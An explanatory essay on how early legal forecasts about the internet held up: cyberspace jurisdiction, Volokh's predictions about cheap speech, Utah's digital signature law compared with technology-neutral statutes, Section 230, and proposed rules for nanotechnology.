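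Governments now make such claims routinely. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, quotes Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, who argues that no company, wherever it is based, may sell unsafe toys to British children, much the same argument that Minnesota's attorney general could have made about gamblers in his state.

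Goldsmith accepted that laws would overlap and thought this was ordinary. In 1993, for example, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers because their conduct, though legal in England, had substantial effects in the United States. The internet also causes harm across borders even if nobody regulates it, and Goldsmith complained that sceptics counted the harm German rules did to foreigners but ignored the harm foreign websites did to Germans.

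Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, defended the original position and called himself "an unrepentant Exceptionalist". He granted that one download to Singapore may be no harder for lawyers to deal with than one book sent there by post, but argued that there were now many more such transactions. He asked readers to picture a map with a light wherever an event affects Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would be on or near the island, and even in 1950 there would be a bright cluster there. On a map of online events, the lights would be scattered across the world. Lawyers had developed the rule that a state may regulate foreign acts with local effects when such acts were unusual, but online the rule would apply to almost everything.

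Post used a court case to show that a sensible rule can break down at scale. In 1995 a critic of the Church of Scientology posted copyrighted works by its founder to an online discussion group. Computers at his internet provider, Netcom, copied them automatically, as did computers all over the world. Under settled law, making a copy was an infringement even if the copier knew nothing about it. The judge refused to hold Netcom directly liable, because the same reasoning would have made the operator of every server that passed the messages on liable too.

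He also objected that the owner of an American website has never consented to be governed by Singapore. Goldsmith answered that companies such as CompuServe profit from being in a country and can leave if they dislike its laws. That argument is reasonable for a company with an office in the country. It is weaker for someone who has never been there, although such a person is also the hardest to punish.

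Technology that locates internet users, which Johnson and Post did not expect, has eased the conflict they foresaw. A company that knows where its users are can show different content in different countries, and courts can limit their orders to users in particular places. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that when Google had to remove a search result under European privacy law, that law did not require it to do so worldwide. But location checks are little help when a government demands information about a company's operations, as Ofcom did with 4chan.

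Johnson and Post hoped that governments would respond to overlapping claims with restraint, but some American legislators would rather retaliate. Tsai's post describes two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would strip foreign regulators of their immunity and let Americans sue them over such orders. On 4chan's side, Byrne (2025) argues in *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* that the law of the place where the server stands should govern the site. For his clients that means American law, not an independent cyberspace. In 1996 Johnson and Post thought the server's location hardly mattered.

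### Could cyberspace govern itself?

Netanel thought earlier critics had already dealt with Johnson and Post's claim that states could not regulate the internet, so he examined their other claim, that self-government would be freer and more democratic. He doubted it, largely because its supporters relied so much on people's freedom to leave.

Netanel argued that if people can easily leave an online group, it may never be stable enough to develop shared rules. If leaving is hard, those who disagree are stuck with whatever the operator decides. A majority could also shut out minorities, and people who could not afford a connection would have no say. Somebody would have to make and enforce basic rules for the whole network, and he expected that body to be at least as remote from ordinary people as the governments it replaced.

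Goldsmith objected that internet users' own rules could affect people who had never agreed to them. Two companies can agree that Japanese law will govern their contract, because contract law mostly supplies default rules that the parties may change. But they can't agree to exempt themselves from criminal law, which is mandatory and often protects third parties. Someone defamed in a chat room may never have visited it or accepted its rules.

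No government ever agreed to the general deference that Johnson and Post proposed, so their claim about such a regime cannot yet be tested as a whole. They correctly expected the operators of thousands of online spaces to impose different rules by contract, and people now accept such rules whenever they open an account. But the companies that own the largest services write most of these rules, and users have little say in them.

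Post continued to hope for something more democratic. Zuckerman, an internet scholar who once discussed the subject with him, recalls that Post later thought law for the internet should grow from the bottom up. Post's example was Second Life, a virtual world whose users had set up their own banks. He thought it better to govern these banks under the community's own laws than under a jumble of national ones. One of the banks collapsed in 2007, and its depositors lost their money. In January 2008 Linden Lab, which ran Second Life, banned anyone from offering interest there without proof of registration with a real-world government.

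## What did lawyers expect the internet to do to speech and the press?

Linden Lab could ban banks from Second Life because it owned the virtual world. In *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, Eugene Volokh (1995) expected companies in that position to have little control over what people said. Volokh had a degree in mathematics and computer science and had just begun teaching law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He wrote the article for a *Yale Law Journal* symposium on new media and the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits the government's power to restrict speech. His predictions are easier to check than most legal forecasts because he described in detail how people would buy a song or read a column, and often what they would pay.

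He started from the cost of distribution. Twentieth-century news organisations needed newsprint, transmitters and broadcasting licences to reach an audience. Hurwitz and Langvardt explain in their introduction to a collection on media and technology that the few who could afford these became "gatekeepers" and decided what was fit to print.

Volokh's main example was music. If 50,000 people across the United States like a certain kind of music, only a handful of them use any one record shop, so the shop won't give an album of it shelf space, and a label that expects few sales won't pay to make it. An electronic database doesn't have limited shelf space. A band could make a master recording for about $1,000 and submit it without first persuading a label, and anyone with a connection could buy it.

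He expected much the same for columns, books and television. Speech would become more varied, since a columnist could get by on a few thousand scattered readers. Speakers and listeners would take control from intermediaries, the firms that carry, host or select what others publish. Speakers would no longer need a publisher's approval, and listeners could choose their own mix of material.

### How the predictions turned out

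Volokh republished the article in instalments in 2025 to see what he had got right and wrong. Reason's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* opens with two mistakes he identified. He had called the coming high-speed network the "infobahn", and he had expected people to print out daily newsletters to read. He gave hardly any dates, so for most of his claims we can check only whether what he predicted arrived and in what form.

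| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People will get almost any recording at home | Spotify launched in 2008 | Held |
| They will watch films and programmes whenever they like | Netflix began streaming in 2007 | Held |
| They will read on a portable screen the size of a book | Amazon released the Kindle in 2007 | Held |
| Columns will arrive on home printers every morning | People read them on screens, as Volokh conceded in 2025 | Failed |
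| Newspapers will lose a vast amount of classified advertising | US classified revenue fell by about three quarters from 2000 to 2012 | Held |
| Readers will set their own mix of news | By 2025 about half of US adults got some news from social media, where software does most of the choosing | Partly held |
| People may have less common ground | By 2019 Republicans and Democrats mostly trusted different news channels | Partly held |
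| A service that rejects a speaker will have little effect | Donald Trump lost about 88 million Twitter followers in January 2021 | Failed |

Volokh was less accurate about formats and prices. He thought listeners would download albums for $3 to $5 and record them onto a digital cassette or MiniDisc. In a footnote, he said they might instead play music straight from the database, perhaps for a fee per play, which is much closer to how Spotify works. He also described a home radio service that would take requests such as '60s rock, some bluegrass, songs for people who like Talking Heads, and "no Steely Dan".

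He called the reading tablet a "cbook" in the version that Reason reprinted. He expected it to stay fairly expensive while the books fell to between $1 and $4. Instead, the device became cheap. Amazon charged $399 for the first Kindle and $79 for its cheapest model four years later. Most of the books did not become cheap, and new e-books from large publishers often cost more than $10.

The printed columns never appeared, but writers now sell subscriptions directly to readers. Volokh calculated that a columnist with 30,000 subscribers, each paying about $7.50 a year, would earn $150 a day. Writers on Substack, a newsletter service founded in 2017, commonly charge $5 a month or more, so they can make a living from far fewer subscribers.

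Classified advertisements, the notices for jobs, flats and used cars, brought in 40% of newspapers' advertising revenue in the late 1980s. Volokh pointed out that a renter could search a database for every one-bedroom flat under $850 a month within three miles of UCLA, and a printed page could not compete with that. Hilden (2008) described free sites such as Craigslist as a threat to the whole business. According to the newspaper industry's association, US classified revenue fell from about $19.6 billion in 2000 to $4.6 billion in 2012.

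Volokh was right about the advertisements but too hopeful about the newspapers. He thought electronic delivery would save so much money that publications would be easier to start and keep profitable. He came closer in another footnote, where he noted that shareholders of a newspaper with a very successful classified service might still not want to spend the profits on a print edition that lost money.

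The claim about common ground is hard to score because he hedged it. He said only that more varied sources might leave people with less shared knowledge, and that people might become marginally more closed-minded. In a late 2019 Pew survey of Americans, about two thirds of Republicans trusted Fox News, about two thirds of Democrats trusted CNN, and most people in each party distrusted the other side's channel. But both are cable channels, so the internet can't be the only cause of this divide.

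### The new gatekeepers

Volokh expected intermediaries to remain, running the music databases and the services that sold columns. A pressure group might persuade one of them to drop gangsta rap, but he thought this would hardly matter, because other services would take the business at once. If every mainstream service refused to carry it, an all-gangsta-rap service "could easily spring up". He calculated that a database with 1% of the US music market could make almost $10 million a year by adding $1 to the price of each album.

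That reasoning works for a shop, because a small database can offer the same songs as a large one and a listener loses nothing by switching. But people join a social network because other people are already there, and a new network has almost nobody. Volokh barely considered such services. For lack of space, he left out bulletin boards, mailing lists and newsgroups, the parts of the early internet that most resembled social media.

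Volokh's prediction was tested in January 2021, when Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. Many of his supporters had joined Parler, a smaller network with looser rules. Within days, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline for about a month. Trump's own network, Truth Social, opened in February 2022 and six months later he had about 4 million followers there. A rival did appear, as Volokh had predicted, but most of Trump's audience did not move to it. Trump got his Twitter account back in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

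Volokh also foresaw that people would have far too much to choose from, most of it junk. He expected thousands of independent reviewers to sort it for them. A reviewer with 10,000 subscribers paying $5 to $10 a year could make a decent living, and a listener who disliked one reviewer's taste could switch to another. But on the large platforms, the company that carries the posts also ranks them, using what it knows about each user, and few users can replace the ranking without leaving the network.

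He forecast costs better than he forecast who would control speech, and he had much better evidence about costs. Disk space had fallen from a bit under $2 a megabyte to about 50 cents in a year, and CD players had fallen from about $1,000 to under $100 in a decade. He only had to assume that such trends would continue. He couldn't have used them to predict who would control speech, because that depended on what would still be scarce when distribution was cheap.

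Magarian (2021), in *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy*, argues that speakers with money now outbid others for an audience's attention, much as they once outbid them for access to the presses. Volokh had anticipated part of this. He wrote that making speech available everywhere did not mean that anyone would hear it, but he expected wealth to matter much less than before.

Old recordings were scarce too. Volokh knew that record labels owned the copyright in many of them and might refuse to license them to competitors, but he thought competition would force the labels to agree. The labels did license their music, but they kept much of their bargaining power because every streaming service needs their catalogues. Universal, Sony and Warner still account for most of the industry's revenue.

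Volokh came to accept that intermediaries had returned. "Oligarchy, how quickly many have come to miss you!" he wrote in *What Cheap Speech Has Done* (2021). He explains why in *The Return to Intermediary Control*, an extract published in Reason. The First Amendment stops the US government from banning most hateful or false speech, and the internet has removed the expense that used to keep extremists quiet. People who can't accept uncontrolled speech have therefore asked private companies to control it. *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (Bhagwat, 2025) describes this as the main progressive remedy for social media, with platforms expected to block harmful content as newspapers and broadcasters supposedly did.

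Volokh called the new control "more oligarchical than ever", because Facebook, Google and Twitter held so much of it, whereas editors at many newspapers and stations had once shared it. But he also thought it was less complete. Facebook rejects a tiny fraction of what people try to post, while newspaper editors published only the few items they chose. Someone banned from Facebook today still has more outlets than someone whose letter the local paper rejected in 1990. So the 1995 article correctly predicted that ordinary speakers would gain power, but wrongly expected intermediaries to end up with little.

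### Was cheap speech good for democracy?

Later legal writers mostly agree that Volokh predicted the technology correctly. The constitutional scholar Chemerinsky writes that Volokh's prediction "has come to fruition in an exponential way". Richard Hasen, an expert on election law, called the article "remarkably prescient" in the abstract of a 2018 reply. He credited Volokh with foreseeing services like Spotify and Netflix, reading tablets and the end of newspaper classifieds.

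Hasen disagreed that the results were good. He argued that cheap speech had weakened institutions that used to keep American politics stable. When a local newspaper closes, fewer people watch state and local officials, so he expected more corruption. Political parties lose their power to keep demagogues out once candidates can reach voters directly. Because anyone can publish, falsehoods also compete with sources that people used to trust.

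Most of these worries appear in the 1995 article, though Volokh gave them less weight. He asked what would happen when the Ku Klux Klan could reach hundreds of thousands of supporters, and he warned that candidates might send small groups messages they would not want everyone to see. He also expected some speakers to be less careful about facts than professional editors. But he thought most new speakers might be no worse than the existing media, and that American society was unlikely to fall apart.

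Scholars still dispute how much of the harm comes from the technology. In *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us from the Scourge*, Hasen (2022) answers several critics of his book *Cheap Speech*, including the law professor Guy Charles. Charles thinks the main problem is that many voters want information that suits their party, whether or not it is true. If he is right, the internet has made it easier to supply what people already wanted, and better labels on false stories would help only those who care whether a story is true. Julie Cohen, another law professor, puts more blame on the platforms, which make money by keeping people's attention and so have little reason to calm them down.

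In October 2020 the UC Davis law school held a symposium for the article's 25th anniversary. Magarian, who spoke there, thought Volokh's forecast of more plentiful information was "substantially accurate". By 2004, 44% of US internet users had posted their own material online. In a 2014 Pew survey, 87% said the internet had made them better informed, although that measures only how informed they felt.

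Magarian complained that the benefits were uneven. In 2019 only 57% of US families with incomes under $25,000 had internet access at home, compared with 79% of those earning between $75,000 and $99,999. Volokh had foreseen that some people would be unable to afford the equipment and suggested public vending machines for music. Smartphones filled much of that gap instead, and 71% of adults with incomes under $30,000 owned one in 2019. Magarian also argued that cheap speech can hurt minorities. The usual advice is to answer bad speech with better speech, but a small group finds this harder when many more people can join in the attack.

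Volokh wrote mostly about distributing speech, and he expected high production costs, from $500,000 to over $1 million for an hour of good television, to slow the spread of new programmes. Chen (2021), in *Cheap Speech Creation*, pointed out that the cost of making speech had fallen sharply too. In May 2020, for example, a teenager filmed the killing of George Floyd on her phone, and the video led to protests around the world. Cheap production has also made some kinds of abuse easier. The law professor Mary Anne Franks, whom Hasen quotes, cites a 2019 report that 96% of deepfake videos, which use software to put one person's likeness into footage of another, were pornographic.

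Volokh replied to Hasen in Reason's *Should We Regulate Foreign Speech?*. He agreed that Hasen had identified "a tremendously serious problem" and had few objections to many of his modest proposals, but thought stronger restrictions would probably do more harm than the problem itself. Their main disagreement in that exchange was over Hasen's call for tighter limits on foreign attempts to influence American elections. Volokh imagined a foreign student who gives a presidential campaign evidence of an opponent's misconduct. On Hasen's view, the campaign would commit a crime by accepting it, even though many voters would want to know about the misconduct. Hasen found Volokh's attitude to foreign interference "almost blasé".

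### Did the First Amendment cope?

Volokh also predicted that the First Amendment would work better online than it ever had. The Supreme Court had long assumed that people could answer bad speech with good speech, and that anyone who was offended could look away. These assumptions were often untrue when few people could afford to publish and radio listeners heard offensive words before they could switch off. Volokh thought cheap speech and filtering software would make the assumptions more accurate.

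The Court has kept its basic rules, but other parts of the law have come under strain. The threat of damages can deter a newspaper from printing a libel, but it does little to stop an angry former partner with a website, who may have no money. Section 230, a 1996 statute, also rules out most suits against the platform. In Reason's *What Cheap Speech Has Done*, Volokh describes how courts have turned to orders that forbid people to repeat a libel and can send them to jail if they disobey. About a dozen states still have criminal libel laws, and he estimates that prosecutors bring 20 to 30 cases a year under them. His claim has partly held, since judges did not have to rewrite the First Amendment but did need new ways to deal with speakers who can't pay damages.

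The critics think First Amendment doctrine is now part of the problem. Hasen feared that it would block limits on foreign money and false political advertising, although he did not want to rework it fundamentally. *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (Balkin 2023) argues that when the interests of digital companies and their users conflict, the First Amendment will mostly protect the companies. The Supreme Court considered such a conflict in 2024, in cases about Florida and Texas laws meant to stop large platforms from removing certain posts. It sent the cases back to lower courts, but a majority wrote that a platform that selects and arranges posts for a feed is exercising its own freedom of speech.

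Volokh had tentatively supported treating platforms more like telephone companies, which must carry everyone's calls. Hasen objected that the government has no more right to tell Twitter which politicians to carry than to tell the *New York Times*. In 1995 Volokh had proposed no such duty for the new electronic services, because he expected speakers turned away by one service to find another.

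## Which early internet statutes lasted?

The Utah Digital Signature Act was signed on 9 March 1995, the year Volokh published his forecast. Utah's legislature assumed that people would soon sign electronic documents with public-key cryptography, a mathematical technique from 1976. The Act addressed a real problem, because older statutes required many contracts to be written and signed, and lawyers were unsure whether an electronic message would count. The drafters' notes to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) cite a study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep cancelled paper cheques.

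Utah chose a technology-specific rule, which names or assumes a particular technical method. Other legislatures addressed the same problem with technology-neutral rules, which state a result and leave the method open. They all acted within about five years of each other, which makes it possible to compare how the two kinds of rule fared.

### How a public-key signature works

A digital signature of the kind Utah had in mind is not a picture of someone's handwriting. It works like this:

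1. Alice's software generates a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When she signs a contract, the software runs the text through a hash function, which reduces a document of any length to a short digest. Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, gives a crude example: add up the number codes of all the letters and keep the last three digits. Real hash functions are far more complex, and two different documents almost never share a digest.
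3. The software encrypts the digest with her private key. The result is her signature, and she sends it with the contract.
4. Bob's software decrypts the signature with her public key and works out the digest of the contract he received. If the two digests match, whoever holds the private key signed exactly that text.

Scoville printed two signed versions of an email about a software licence, one with a price of $14,500 and the other with a price of $4,500. Removing the digit changed most of the signature, so a customer who altered the price could not present the old signature as valid.

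None of this proves that the key belongs to Alice, because an impostor could publish a key under her name. To solve that problem, Alice takes her public key and some identification to a certification authority, which issues a certificate, signed with its own key, stating that the public key is hers. A higher body vouches for the authority. If a thief copies Alice's private key, the authority revokes her certificate, and Bob is supposed to check a list of revoked certificates before he relies on her signature.

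### Who paid for a stolen key?

Utah's Department of Commerce was to license certification authorities and vouch for them. Licences were optional, but a digital signature met any legal requirement for a signature if a licensed authority had certified the signer's key. A document signed this way also counted as written and had the same standing in court as a notarised one.

*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996), a law student's article on the Act, examined who would bear the loss from a forgery. Under the Act, a customer had to take reasonable care of her private key. If a signature matched her certificate, a court had to presume that she had made it, and she generally needed clear and convincing evidence to show otherwise. A licensed authority that had followed the rules owed nothing for a forgery. If it had certified the wrong person, it owed at most the limit stated in the certificate.

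Biddle imagined a customer, Susan, who keeps her key on a floppy disk. A hacker copies the key with a virus, uses it to sign a $10,000 electronic cheque and disappears. Susan has to go to court and prove both that she did not sign and that she was careful, although the Act did not say whether letting in a virus was careless. If she fails, she loses the $10,000. A commentator quoted in FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* described the risk this way: "Grandma chooses a poor password and loses her house." If the hacker had stolen Susan's credit card number instead, federal law would have limited her loss to $50. Biddle thought federal law would probably override Utah's for this particular cheque too, but it would not help with most other forged contracts.

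Biddle was right that Utah's Act put an open-ended risk on the person least able to judge it. There was still a case for the rule, because people who lose nothing when a thief uses their key have less reason to guard it, and authorities that had to insure every transaction would charge a lot for certificates. Biddle's warning about actual losses was never properly tested, because so few people signed up.

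### Why the Utah Act failed

Other states copied the Act before anyone had used it. A committee of the American Bar Association had planned to publish a model statute in 1995 but put it off, and one member told Biddle that most of the committee thought such legislation unnecessary. States that wanted a model therefore used Utah's, and by April 1996 legislators in five states had considered bills based directly on it. Scoville counted at least six states with comprehensive laws of this kind by 1999, but still could not find any court decision on whether a cryptographically signed message was valid. Legislators were therefore acting on an untested legal-fit claim, that existing law could not handle such messages.

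In Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked*, George Danielson, Utah's digital signatures coordinator, predicted that national banks would certify keys for large transactions and that "Nick and Tony's Body Shop" on the corner would supply a $250 key for shopping from the Sears catalogue over the internet. He also said private companies would build the system and the government would regulate it only lightly.

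Utah licensed its first certification authority, Digital Signature Trust, on 19 November 1997, more than two and a half years after the governor signed the Act. Jueneman (1997), in *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust*, congratulated everyone involved but added that "history will decide whether this initiative will be successful". In October 2000 the company was still confident that the technology would be widely adopted, according to BizWest (2000).

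Shoppers had already found that they did not need digital signatures. Udell (2002), in *Utah's PKI experiment*, explained that online shops took credit cards because they did not want to burden customers with another registration. The shops relied on the $50 limit on cardholders' liability for fraud to reassure people, and wrote off the fraud as a cost of doing business. That limit, the consumer protection Biddle had contrasted with the Act, was thus one reason the market could do without digital signatures.

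By 2005 a senator was planning to repeal the Act. Windley (2005), formerly the state's chief information officer, did not object in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, because nobody was using it. The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, eleven years after the original. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, the Act was repealed because the technology had not been widely adopted in Utah and newer laws had rejected favouring one technology.

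A critic writing in Financial Cryptography (2006) went further and blamed Utah-style laws for holding digital signatures back. That seems doubtful, since consumers did not adopt digital signatures in states without such laws either. Public-key cryptography itself did very well. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, and software companies sign their updates. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and they do not need a Utah licence to do so. The Act's drafters chose a sound technology but expected consumers to use it to sign documents, rather than companies to use it to secure websites and software.

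### Laws that left the method open

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law for states to adopt, and its drafters described their approach as "minimalist and procedural". Under the Act, an electronic signature is any sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it, and no one may refuse to recognise a signature just because it is electronic. The Act defines "electronic" broadly enough to cover future methods of storing data, including biological and chemical ones. It also has a clause on contracts made by software agents.

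Under this definition, clicking an "agree" button can count as signing. In *UETA and Digital Signatures*, Windley (2003) found this disconcerting because a click did not feel weighty enough to be binding, and he thought most technical people had hoped for something more secure. But 41 states had adopted the model law by December 2002, including Utah, which had both kinds of statute in force for six years.

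Congress applied the same basic rule nationwide in the E-Sign Act, signed on 30 June 2000. States could keep their own rules if they adopted the uniform act or met certain conditions. One condition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), is that a state may not give greater legal status to a specific technology. This directly rejected Utah's method, although states could still choose a technology for their own purchasing.

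The E-Sign Act has aged unevenly. People rely on its basic rule whenever they accept terms online. But a company that wants to replace legally required paper notices with electronic ones must first tell the consumer what hardware and software she needs, and she must then consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates she can open the files. Although the Act is neutral about signatures, these requirements rest on assumptions about the computers of its day. They made sense when many people could not open an attachment. They are mostly a nuisance now, but were still in the 2023 edition of the code.

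The uniform act lasted partly because it attempted less, so its survival doesn't simply show that neutral rules work and specific ones fail. Its drafters did not set up an industry or decide who pays when someone forges a signature. If Susan denies that she signed, the act leaves the question to the ordinary law of contracts and evidence. Utah's legislators tried to answer that question in advance and answered it badly, but it still needs an answer.

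### Europe kept a favoured signature

The European Union took a middle course in its 1999 directive on electronic signatures. Courts could not reject a signature merely for being electronic, but member states had to treat it like a handwritten one only if it met certain security requirements and rested on a "qualified" certificate. In practice, public-key cryptography was the technology that met the requirements, though the directive did not name it.

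At first the EU's favoured type, the qualified signature, did little better than Utah's. When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2006, it found that people had adopted qualified signatures much more slowly than it had expected. Banks, for example, mostly let customers approve payments with passwords and one-time codes. The EU could have dropped the favoured tier on that evidence, as Utah had.

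Instead the EU replaced the directive with the eIDAS regulation of 2014, which has applied to electronic signatures since July 2016. The regulation kept the qualified signature and required every member state to recognise qualified signatures from the others. It also made them easier to use by letting a provider hold the private key on a secure server, so that customers could sign from a phone. Previously they had typically needed a smart card and a card reader. The EU amended the regulation in 2024 and gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, with which they can make qualified signatures for free for private purposes.

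Utah had lacked a good way to get signing keys to the public. Danielson's plan depended on consumers paying a private company for a key before there was much they could do with it. From 2002 Estonia's government put keys and certificates on the national identity card, so people could sign digitally without buying a key separately. Estonians now routinely sign contracts and official forms this way. Windley suggested something similar for Utah in 2005, a digital signature with every driving licence.

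The European record therefore counts against a rule that legislators should never favour a technology. Europe's favoured signature survived its slow start because people could lawfully use simpler ones in the meantime and legislators later changed the details. Some governments also gave people a reason to use it. Utah did not forbid other signatures either, but it left their status to older law, whose uncertainty had prompted the Act.

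### The two halves of the Communications Decency Act

The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. Legislators were worried that children would find pornography online, and the Act contained two different responses.

The first, from Senator James Exon, made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where a child could see it. The penalty was up to two years in prison. A website had a defense if it had asked visitors for a credit card or an adult identification number. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck these rules down in *Reno v. ACLU* because the terms were vague and covered much that adults had a right to read. Most non-commercial sites could not afford to check ages, so they would have had to remove the material.

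Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a separate opinion, compared Exon's law to a zoning rule that keeps children out of adult shops. She accepted that most websites could not yet tell who was a child, a problem Lessig also took up, but noted that the technology for checking was developing. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. The Texas law survived partly because checks had become cheaper, but it was also much narrower. It covered commercial sites with a substantial share of sexual material, while Exon's rules applied to almost anyone who posted anything. Exon had foreseen age checks, but his criminal law depended on them before most websites could use them.

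Two members of the House of Representatives, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote the second response, now known as Section 230. They were reacting to a New York court decision of May 1995. Someone had used a message board on Prodigy, an online service, to accuse the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court held that Prodigy could be liable for libel, like a newspaper, because it had tried to keep its boards family-friendly by removing offensive messages. Four years earlier a court had found CompuServe not liable in a similar case because it did not review what people posted, so a company could apparently protect itself by not moderating at all.

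Cox and Wyden reversed this. Section 230 provides that no one may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A service also keeps its protection if it removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The section makes exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law, including copyright.

The two congressmen understood the problem of scale. Prodigy's users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, too many for its staff to read, and later services had vastly more. The congressmen also wrote the statute in general terms, covering software that lets people "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is broad enough to describe a search engine or a social media feed. In a 2023 brief to the Supreme Court, they argued that they had deliberately made the law technology-neutral and that it protected recommendations.

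Cox and Wyden were less successful in predicting who would choose what users see. Section 230's stated aims include giving users more control over what they receive, and the two expected parents to install blocking software. Volokh made a similar forecast in the same period, and it was wrong in the same way. Cox and Wyden also did not have in mind software that composes its own answers. Both said in 2023 that they did not think Section 230 protected chatbots like ChatGPT, whose words do not simply come from "another" provider.

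### What does a long life prove?

A law can last because people ignore it, so its age is no evidence that it has been useful. Washington State copied Utah's system in 1996 and kept it until 2019. By then no certification authority held a licence, and supporters of the repeal called the provisions "outdated and not used", according to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1908* (2019). Both chambers voted unanimously for repeal. Minnesota has not repealed its law. Minnesota Statutes' *Licensure and Qualifications of Certification Authorities* (2025) still requires a licensed authority's customers to prove their identity in person, unless the secretary of state waives the requirement.

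Section 230 is different because courts apply it constantly and people disagree strongly about it. One early case shows its drawbacks. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he received threatening calls, at one point about every two minutes. He complained to the company repeatedly, but in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even though it knew about the messages. Congress could have limited the protection to services that did not know, and critics such as Justice Clarence Thomas think the text allowed a narrower reading.

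Supporters reply that a rule based on notice would lead services to delete anything controversial, and that American internet companies could not have grown without Section 230's protection. Copyright offers a partial test, because Section 230 does not cover it. Under a 1998 statute, a service must generally remove infringing material after a proper notice to keep its protection from damages. YouTube and Facebook grew under both statutes, so the notice rule did not prevent their growth. But people have used false copyright notices to get lawful material taken down, much as supporters feared.

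Section 230 is still in force in 2026, but its reach has shrunk. Congress removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking in 2018. A 2025 law gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to take down intimate images published without consent, a requirement that took effect in May 2026. Courts have also allowed more lawsuits over companies' own conduct. In 2024 an appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended to her. The judges cited the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion on feeds and reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by somebody else.

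In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Members of Congress have criticised the section for years, but many Democrats want platforms to remove more content, while many Republicans want them to remove less. Section 230 has therefore lasted partly because its critics disagree about what should replace it.

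## What became of the law proposed for nanotechnology?

Frederick Fiedler and Glenn Reynolds published the first law review article on nanotechnology in 1994, when the machines they were planning for existed only in drawings and calculations. They asked whether existing statutes would fit the technology, who would own the inventions and who would pay for any harm. Diana Bowman recalls in The SciTech Lawyer's *Nanotechnology* (2019) that they meant the article as more of a "wakeup call than a road map".

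Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, kept writing about molecular manufacturing into the 2000s. By 2006 other lawyers had turned to nanomaterials, which companies were already selling.

### Rules for machines that nobody had built

Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, imagines "assemblers", computer-driven machines many times smaller than a full stop. They would pick up single atoms with sticky arms and join them together. With enough assemblers, a chemist could design a molecule on a screen and have the product in minutes. Later models might build rocket engines or search for cancer cells.

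Some people feared that an assembler able to copy itself would turn everything on Earth into more assemblers, which they called the "grey goo" problem. *It's Time for the Environmentalists to Think Small*, an early article for environmental lawyers, argued that only nuclear war could cause a comparable catastrophe, and complained that these lawyers had ignored the danger. Reynolds thought grey goo was virtually impossible to create by accident and difficult to create even on purpose. He worried more about deliberate abuse, such as artificial diseases that would lie dormant in an enemy population until a signal set them off.

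He considered three ways to govern such machines, beginning with a complete ban on the research. A ban on assemblers alone would let scientists develop everything up to the last step, while a ban broad enough to prevent that would also cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology. The work was easy to hide because it needed only computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Officials would have to approve any research close to what was banned, which would slow legitimate science. The ban would also have to be perfect, because if it stopped 99.999% of the research, a rogue state might do the rest and have the technology to itself.

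A government could instead reserve the technology for its armed forces, as the United States had tried to do with atomic weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Reynolds retells the story of a prominent scientist who did some weapons calculations in his own laboratory and, in 1953, asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to keep them in. He had broken the law by doing the calculations without a security clearance, and officials regarded him as "unclearable". Reynolds expected secrecy to cause even more trouble in nanotechnology, where far more people had the basic knowledge. He also did not want Pentagon officials to decide who received a cure for old age, and he thought secret military devices would be less reliable than civilian ones.

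Reynolds preferred modest regulation with open civilian research, modelled on the gene-splicing guidelines that grew out of the 1975 Asilomar conference. In his view, those guidelines had prevented misuse and kept the public's confidence while a new industry grew. Many companies followed them though no law required them to. He also argued that strict rules can be self-defeating. US law required such strict limits on workplace poisons that, by a 1990 count he cites, the regulator had controlled only ten.

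The Foresight Institute, a Californian foundation concerned with future technologies, had already drafted guidelines of this kind at a workshop in Monterey in February 1999, in which Reynolds and Eric Drexler both took part. *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology* (Reynolds 2001) reprints them. The central rule was that no artificial machine should be able to copy itself in the natural environment. Designers could ensure this by making machines depend on a broadcast signal, or on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. They were also to encrypt each machine's instructions so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint, which would stop the machines from evolving. Insurers could offer discounts to companies that complied, and only people who accepted the guidelines would get the most powerful tools. Nobody has yet had a machine to apply the guidelines to, so they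 cannot yet be tested.

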